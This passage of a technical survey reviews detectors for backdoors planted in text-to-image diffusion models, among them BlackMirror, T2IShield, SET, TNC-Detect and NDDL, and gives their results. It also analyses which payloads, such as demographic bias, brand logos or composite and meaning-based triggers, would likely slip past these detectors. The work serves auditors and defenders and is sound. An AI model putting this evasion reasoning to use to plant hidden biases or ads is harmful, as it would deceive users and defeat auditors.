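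*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also searches for biased prompts without a human-made list. Its method needs "grey-box" access, meaning some access to the model's workings, so an auditor who can see only images can't use it.

### BlackMirror: comparing the request with the result

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each prompt as it arrives. Nobody has to search for triggers, because users supply them in their prompts.

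A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times, and the program keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists. Objects in both the prompt and the picture count as safe, while any that were added or are missing are suspicious. If a prompt for a dog produces a cat, for example, the cat was added and the dog is missing.

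Ordinary models also add things nobody asked for, such as a tree in the background. The program therefore removes some of the safe objects from the prompt and generates five new pictures. The trigger should still be in the shortened prompts, so a planted cat will keep appearing, while a stray tree will probably vanish. For each new object $o$, the judge estimates the probability $s_i(o)$ that picture $i$ contains it, and the program averages the results:

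$$s(o) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i(o).$$

The method checks for missing objects by averaging the probability that an object is absent, and it raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.999. It uses similar checks for inserted patches and unrequested artistic styles.

Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including those by Struppek and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues. Half of the test prompts contained the trigger. The table compares BlackMirror with UFID, an earlier black-box method that varies the prompt and raises an alarm if the pictures remain too similar.

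| Payload | Triggered prompts caught, BlackMirror | False alarms, BlackMirror | False alarms, UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced (4 attacks) | 86–100% | 0–14% | 38–60% |
| One fixed picture (1 attack) | 100% | 28% | 0% |
| Inserted patch (1 attack) | 96% | 16% | 60% |
| Black-and-white style (2 attacks) | 96–100% | 20–28% | 60–68% |
| Average of all eight | 95.4% | 15.1% | 48.8% |

The paper's text gives a false-alarm rate below 5% for object replacement, but its results go up to 14.3%. The second round of pictures is essential because the average false-alarm rate was 93.1% without it. UFID is better suited to a backdoor that always produces the same picture, because that is the pattern it tests for.

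On a different set of payloads, BlackMirror caught an average of 90.1% of triggered prompts and raised false alarms on 11.0% of prompts without a trigger. It caught only 52% when the backdoor turned motorbikes into bicycles, perhaps because "bike" can mean either one.

These results are good for a method that uses only prompts and pictures, but 15.1% is a high false-alarm rate for a public service. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about one alarm in 160 would be real. A deployer couldn't block every flagged picture, but they could look for words that recur in flagged prompts.

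BlackMirror is also impractical for a blind search. It took about 25 seconds per prompt on two graphics cards. At that speed, checking a million word pairs would take almost ten months, and it would produce about 150,000 false alarms.

### Can BlackMirror catch payloads that fit the prompt?

None of the eight attacks planted a demographic bias, a mood or a brand on a suitable product. The method would probably miss most such payloads, because it looks for a mismatch between the request and the picture.

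A bloody scene around a dog should be easy to catch, since the blood is an addition and appeared in 98% of pictures in the attack by Jiang and colleagues. But BlackMirror's object comparison accepts an object that is a more specific kind of the other, so a woman generated for "professor" doesn't count as a mismatch, and neither does a Starbucks cup generated for "cup". The patch check might notice the logo, but it looks for parts of the picture that seem pasted in, so it could miss a logo that blends into the cup.

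Einstein's top hat is a better candidate because it is an extra object. But to reach the average of 0.999, the hat must be clearly present in all five new pictures. Over varied prompts it appeared in 47.4% of pictures, so all five would show it only about 2% of the time. Even at the 74.3% measured with a single prompt, this would happen only 23% of the time, so the program would usually classify the hat as an accident.

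Composite triggers cause a further problem because Li and colleagues assume that safe objects are unrelated to the trigger. If the trigger is the combination of "doctor" and "reading", the picture shows a doctor, so the program may remove "doctor" from the prompt and switch the backdoor off during the test.

If the method were extended to attributes such as sex and skin colour and its threshold lowered, it would also flag inherited bias. A clean model might always draw scientists as men or always put dogs on grass, so stability can distinguish a planted payload from a chance result but not from a strong default. The problem may be worse on newer generators. Of the four models that Cohen and colleagues compared, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the most varied output and FLUX.1 Schnell the least.

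### Comparison with a trusted model

A clean copy of the same version largely solves this problem, but the auditor has to estimate the clean rate, which takes more images. For "doctor" alone, with the same error rates as before, the test needs about 77 images from each model instead of 35 from one. For 1,000 words, it needs about 280 images per word from each model, or 560,000 in all. The auditor can reuse the clean model's images to test every other suspect copy of that version.

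A difference between the models doesn't prove an attack, because harmless fine-tuning for portraits, for example, may change the age and sex of the people in every picture. It helps to check whether the change is confined to prompts containing a few particular words. If the share of dark-skinned doctors rises by 60 percentage points for "a doctor reading" and by 15 for "a doctor writing", fine-tuning for a new style is an unlikely explanation.

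### When there is no clean model

For a closed commercial service or a model of unknown origin, the auditor has to find a substitute. One option is to use more specific versions of a prompt, as Cohen and colleagues do. These show which possibilities the model underrepresents, but not whether an attacker or the original training data is responsible. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that writes these versions may also be biased. CLIP can compare only the features it recognises.

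Another substitute is a large group of other generators. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) measured bias across many models and counted about 56,240 image generators on Hugging Face. It found that models tuned for an artistic style tended to be more biased, while newer general-purpose and photorealistic models had improved. The auditor should therefore compare a suspect model with others of the same type and, if possible, the same base model.

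A hundred related generators are a much better baseline than one, because they show how much ordinary biases vary. If adding "reading" to "doctor" changes the share of dark-skinned doctors by less than ten percentage points in all of them but by nearly 50 in the suspect model, the auditor has good reason to investigate. Without that comparison, the change would be weaker evidence, since a single ordinary word can have a large effect, as "someone" does on GPT Image 1.5's images.

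The comparison fails if the attacker poisoned the base model that the whole group descends from, because every model in the group might then have the same backdoor and the suspect would look normal. Including a few generators with a different origin gives the auditor some protection, although their ordinary biases will differ more from the suspect's.

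## Finding a backdoor from its prompts and internal signals

An auditor who has the model's weights (white-box access) can follow the calculations that turn a prompt into a picture. Most detectors that use this access check one prompt at a time and score how unusual the model's internal response is. They don't need a list of possible payloads, but they work only if one of the prompts they check contains the trigger.

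### How words compete for each part of the picture

Many of these detectors rely on cross-attention, the part of the denoiser through which each word influences each region of the picture. At every denoising step, the network scores how relevant each word is to each region. It then turns a region's scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad R = AV.$$

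$Q$ describes the regions, and $K$ and $V$ come from the words' embeddings. The weights $A$ determine how much each word counts in each region, and $V$ holds what each word contributes. $R$ is the resulting guidance for the picture. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists in $Q$ and $K$, keeps the scores in a convenient range.

The weights have a fixed total, so increasing one word's weight reduces the weight left for the others. If three words score 3, 1 and 0 for a region, their weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%.

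A word's weights across all the regions form a map. For "a cat on a sofa", the map for "cat" is strongest where the cat appears, and the map for "sofa" is strongest around the cat. A trigger that replaces the whole scene disturbs this pattern because it has to stop the other words from shaping the picture.

### T2IShield

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, built the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image diffusion models. They found that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own. Their simpler test measures how far the $L$ maps $M^{(i)}$ in a prompt differ from their average $\bar{M}$:

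$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M} \rVert.$$

A low value means the maps are nearly alike, which raises an alarm. A second version examines how the maps vary together (their covariance) in more detail. It learned to distinguish clean prompts from triggered ones using 3,000 of each, so it needed examples of backdoors.

The researchers tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Struppek and colleagues' text-encoder backdoor and with VillanDiffusion, an attack on the denoiser. The last column below gives the false-alarm rate, calculated as $r(1-P)/P$, where $r$ is the share of triggered prompts caught and $P$ is the share of alarms that were correct. This formula assumes equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, as in the test set as a whole.

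| Attack | Version | Triggered prompts caught | Correct alarms | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Map difference | 97.8% | 92.5% | 8% |
| Struppek and colleagues | Covariance | 85.8% | 96.6% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | Map difference | 95.8% | 66.1% | 49% |
| VillanDiffusion | Covariance | 95.0% | 80.2% | 23% |

When T2IShield flags a prompt, it searches for the trigger by splitting the prompt in half and generating a picture from each half. It keeps a half that still produces a picture similar to the original and repeats the process until one word remains. Once the researchers knew the triggers, editing the text encoder cut the attack success rate from 97% to 1%.

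A composite trigger could defeat this search. If "doctor" and "reading" end up in different halves, neither half contains the full trigger, and the program may classify a correct alarm as false.

### Later detectors

NaviT2I, a detector from 2025, hides one word of the prompt at a time and measures how much the denoiser's internal activity changes early in generation. It adjusts for how much the word contributes to the prompt's meaning, so a meaningless character that changes the activity a lot stands out.

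*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how attention changes during denoising. This single method is meant to detect attacks on the text encoder, the denoiser and add-on files.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, deliberately disturb the attention. Their detector, SET, multiplies the scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the network turns them into weights:

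$$R^{\lambda} = \operatorname{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V.$$

In the three-word example, doubling the scores raises the leading word's weight from 84% to 98%, and halving them lowers it to 63%. SET measures how much such changes alter $R$ and compares the result with the responses to 1,000 clean prompts.

A case with only two words shows what a backdoor might change. If the words have weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, scores $a$ and $b$, and contributions $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

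$$\left.\frac{dR}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=1} = p_1 p_2\,(a-b)(v_1-v_2).$$

The response is small if a trigger dominates so completely that $p_2$ is almost zero, but it can be large if the trigger competes with a word that contributes something very different. SET therefore checks for departures from the clean pattern in any direction.

Li and colleagues also prove that small changes in scale separate clean from triggered prompts on average, but the proof assumes that the two groups differ in sensitivity. SET uses scaling factors far outside the range the proof covers, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

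Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, avoid the need for weights. Their detector, TNC-Detect, uses a log of the denoiser's noise predictions $\hat{\epsilon}_t$, which the company running the model would have to supply. The mean squared difference between neighbouring steps is

$$\text{TNC}_t = \operatorname{MSE}(\hat{\epsilon}_t, \hat{\epsilon}_{t-1}).$$

A jump well above the normal range for 500 clean prompts triggers an alarm. The clean prompts must use the same guidance scale, which sets how strongly the text steers the image, as the prompts under test, because changing it also changes the noise predictions.

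*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NDDL, a detector that combines several signals. NDDL learns from clean prompts how the attention, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise normally change from one step to the next. It raises an alarm when the actual changes differ too much from its predictions.

### Detection rates and false alarms

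Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Li and colleagues compared SET with earlier detectors on five attacks. These include EvilEdit, which edits the cross-attention weights directly to swap one object for another, and IBA, which has a less visible trigger than the others.

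| Detector | Struppek and colleagues | VillanDiffusion | Zhai and colleagues | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, map difference | 99.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 36.3% | 40.9% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 45.0% | 5.5% |
| Dynamic attention analysis, better version on average | 96.0% | 82.0% | 97.3% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| NaviT2I | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 70.8% | 54.9% |
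| SET | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 83.4% | 92.9% |

The 5.5% means that T2IShield nearly always rated IBA's triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. The EvilEdit column may overstate how well some detectors work. All the triggered prompts mentioned a cat while the clean ones were random captions, so a detector could raise its score by responding to cats.

AUROC ignores where a detector sets its alarm threshold. If half the test prompts contain the trigger, and $r$ and $f$ are the detection and false-alarm rates, then

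$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{r + (1-f)}{2}.$$

SET's accuracy on IBA was only 64.9%, so its detection rate was 30 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Its scores separated triggered prompts from clean ones well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. An auditor without known triggered prompts could not correct the threshold.

SET is also very sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. There is no obvious reason why 200 extra clean prompts should make a detector worse than guessing, so the published settings may just happen to suit these five attacks.

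In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.1% for TNC-Detect and 75.1% for NaviT2I. TNC-Detect was most accurate against VillanDiffusion (96.2%) and least accurate against EvilEdit (74.4%). Its average fell to 78.5% on the larger SDXL. Wang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 only with Zhai and colleagues' attack. TNC-Detect's accuracy in that test was 81.1%, while NaviT2I did little better than guessing.

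NDDL has the best published figures. Its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranged from 96.8% to 99.0% across five attacks, including the add-on backdoor by Lyu and colleagues. With equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, 99% accuracy means a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. Accuracy was lower on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (91.2%) and PixArt-α (92.3%), which have a newer internal design.

To find the trigger, NDDL replaces each word in turn with a filler such as "the" and checks whether the suspicion score falls. It recovered the complete trigger in 98.8% of prompts when the trigger was a single token (one unit of text for the encoder), 98.5% when it was several words, 96.0% when it was a Cyrillic "o" and 89.2% when it was a whole sentence. Replacing words individually should work better for composite triggers than cutting the prompt in half, because replacing either trigger word would switch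 the backdoor off.

Results for the same detector vary widely between studies. The covariance version of T2IShield had an AUROC of 99.8% against Zhai and colleagues' attack in the SET study and 51.4% in *Backdoor Sentinel*, although both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same collection of captions. NaviT2I's AUROC on EvilEdit was 70.8%, 74.8% and 95.5% in the three 2026 studies. Studies can run the same attack with different triggers, payloads and strengths, so a detector's score in one paper is a poor guide to its score in another.

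### Newer attacks and weaker detection

Some triggers don't depend on a particular word, and detectors have been tested on these too. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger by the meaning of the prompt, so differently worded descriptions of the same scene activate it. The table gives the share of prompts that each of four detectors flagged. UFID is the image-based method that BlackMirror was compared with.

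| Detector | Clean model | VillanDiffusion | Meaning-based trigger | Same trigger, single-object payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 99.0% | 12.0% | 34.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 85.8% | 20.1% | 15.7% |
| T2IShield, map difference | 11.4% | 96.7% | 25.8% | 100% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 5.4% | 68.5% | 2.0% | 98.0% |

NaviT2I and UFID flagged hardly more prompts on a model with the meaning-based trigger than on a clean model. The study didn't test SET, TNC-Detect or NDDL, so it is unknown whether they would do better.

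A high detection rate can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues tested IBA with a single-object payload, NaviT2I flagged 76.8% of triggered prompts, but its accuracy was only 46.3%. If half the prompts were clean, it must have flagged about 84% of those too.

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports an attack whose triggers are less visible and whose poisoned images still match their captions. According to the paper, the attack evades mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

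### Which payloads have researchers tested?

The studies report results by attack, not by payload. In the table, "no separate result" means a study gives no figure for that kind of payload, even if one of its attacks could deliver it. The entry for NaviT2I covers the comparisons in the 2026 studies.

| Detector | Object or scene replacement | Style | Unsafe content | Demographic bias | Brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
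| T2IShield | Yes | No separate result | No separate result | No test | No test |
| NaviT2I | Yes | No separate result | No separate result | No test | No test |
| SET | Yes | No separate result | No separate result | No test | No test |
| TNC-Detect | Yes | No separate result | No separate result | No test | No test |
| NDDL | Yes | No separate result | No separate result | No test | No test |

The high detection rates come from attacks that mostly replace what the user asked for. There are good reasons to doubt that detection would work as well on attacks that add bias or brand placement.

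A payload that replaces the whole scene has to override the prompt. The best evidence that this makes the backdoor easier to detect comes from the meaning-based trigger. When researchers changed only the payload, to a single object, the map-difference version of T2IShield flagged all triggered prompts, up from 25.8%.

Replacement doesn't always leave this pattern. EvilEdit can replace a dog with a zebra, but T2IShield detected it at close to chance level or worse in two of the three 2026 studies. The zebra probably takes over the dog's part of the picture while the other words in the prompt keep theirs.

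A backdoor that plants an attribute needs to change even less. In a picture of a doctor reading, it only has to change what the doctor looks like. The word "doctor" can still control the region with the doctor, and "reading" the region with the book. The change could lie in $V$, which holds what each word contributes, and leave the maps in $A$ almost untouched. T2IShield examines only the maps, so it would then miss the backdoor. SET might have a better chance of detecting it because it measures $R$, which depends on both $A$ and $V$.

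TNC-Detect and NDDL check for an abnormal path from noise to picture. But a clean model also generates pictures of dark-skinned doctors, so the path to one may look normal even when a backdoor caused it. The same could apply to a Starbucks cup in a picture of coffee.

The published results support only part of this argument. *Backdoor Sentinel* found that most detectors had more trouble with payloads confined to part of the picture, and T2IShield performed close to chance on Zhai and colleagues' attack. But TNC-Detect reached 93.8% accuracy on the single-token version of that attack, and NaviT2I reached 91.4%, so a small payload can leave a clear signal. It is not yet known whether a planted skin colour or logo does so, but researchers could test this with backdoors they already know how to build.

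When a payload needs no trigger, no prompt is more suspicious than another. SET, TNC-Detect and NDDL all learn what is normal by running clean prompts through the suspect model. If that model puts a logo into pictures whatever the prompt, the detector treats the logo as normal. The auditor would need reference measurements from a trusted copy of the model.

### Damage to related ideas

An auditor with a clean text encoder can also look for a backdoor without finding its trigger. Chen and Zhu measured how far the embedding of a prompt $x$ moved when an attacker tampered with the encoder:

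$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big).$$

None of the key test prompts contained the trigger. Some were close in meaning to the payload, such as "grayscale photo" for a black-and-white payload, and the others were neutral.

| Payload | Average drift of related prompts, relative to neutral ones |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
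| Dog | 1.50 times |

Chen and Zhu attribute this to two conflicting aims in the attacker's training, which pulls triggered prompts towards the payload but is also meant to hold ordinary prompts in place. The payload's own embedding moves little, but the space around it warps, shifting the embeddings of closely related descriptions.

The black-and-white payload also weakened the match between related prompts and their images by as much as a third, but hardly changed it for neutral prompts. The dog payload caused no significant average change ($P = 0.83$). An attack that added an embedding for a new word and left the rest of the encoder unchanged also did little damage.

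Drift is useful to an auditor because it indicates what the payload might be. The auditor could encode thousands of descriptions with both encoders, without generating any images, and look for groups of related descriptions that moved unusually far. A cluster around black-and-white photography would suggest counting black-and-white images, and knowing what to count would greatly reduce the work of searching for a trigger.

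The same comparison might expose the mood bias planted by Huang and colleagues, even though that bias has no trigger, because their module shifts every prompt's embedding in a broadly similar direction. Nobody appears to have tried this, or to have measured drift for a demographic or brand payload.

Drift doesn't prove an attack, since harmless training can cause it too. The method also misses attacks that change only the denoiser, such as VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit. Chen and Zhu argue that disabling a known trigger leaves the surrounding damage in place, so a repaired encoder may still handle some ordinary requests badly.

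### Costs and who can run the checks

Most of these checks take little computation once the auditor has access. T2IShield's analysis took 9 to 36 milliseconds, but it can start only after the picture is generated, which took 14 seconds on the same graphics card. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s comparison, UFID needed 200 denoising steps per prompt, T2IShield 50, TNC-Detect about 8 and NaviT2I 7.

The early detectors could make searching for unknown triggers far more practical. If a 50-step picture takes three seconds, eight steps take about half a second. At that speed, one graphics card could check a million word pairs in six days, compared with almost a year for a search that generates ten images per pair. The faster search is useful only if the detector responds to the backdoor's payload, which remains untested for bias and brands.

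False alarms are the bigger problem for a deployer who screens live prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a detector that catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would be right in only about one alarm in 11, compared with one in 160 for BlackMirror.

A deployer of an open model is best placed to use these methods because it has the weights and sees users' prompts. It can also retrain the model once a prompt is flagged. Wang and colleagues used a single flagged prompt to retrain each backdoored model in about three minutes on one A100 graphics card. Across four attacks, this cut the average attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%. Their method needs another generator to show what the picture should look like, so repairing a planted bias could introduce the other generator's bias.

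Model-sharing sites also hold the weights and could compare each uploaded text encoder with its stated original. They don't see the prompts people later type on their own computers, so they would have to supply test prompts for the other detectors.

Outside auditors of a commercial service depend on the company's cooperation. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes a contract under which the company would hand over its noise logs, possibly to a sealed computing environment that releases only the verdict, but it doesn't build or test that environment. A company paid to place a brand could run the test prompts through a clean model and hand over those logs, so the auditor would need a way to confirm that the logs came from the model the public uses.
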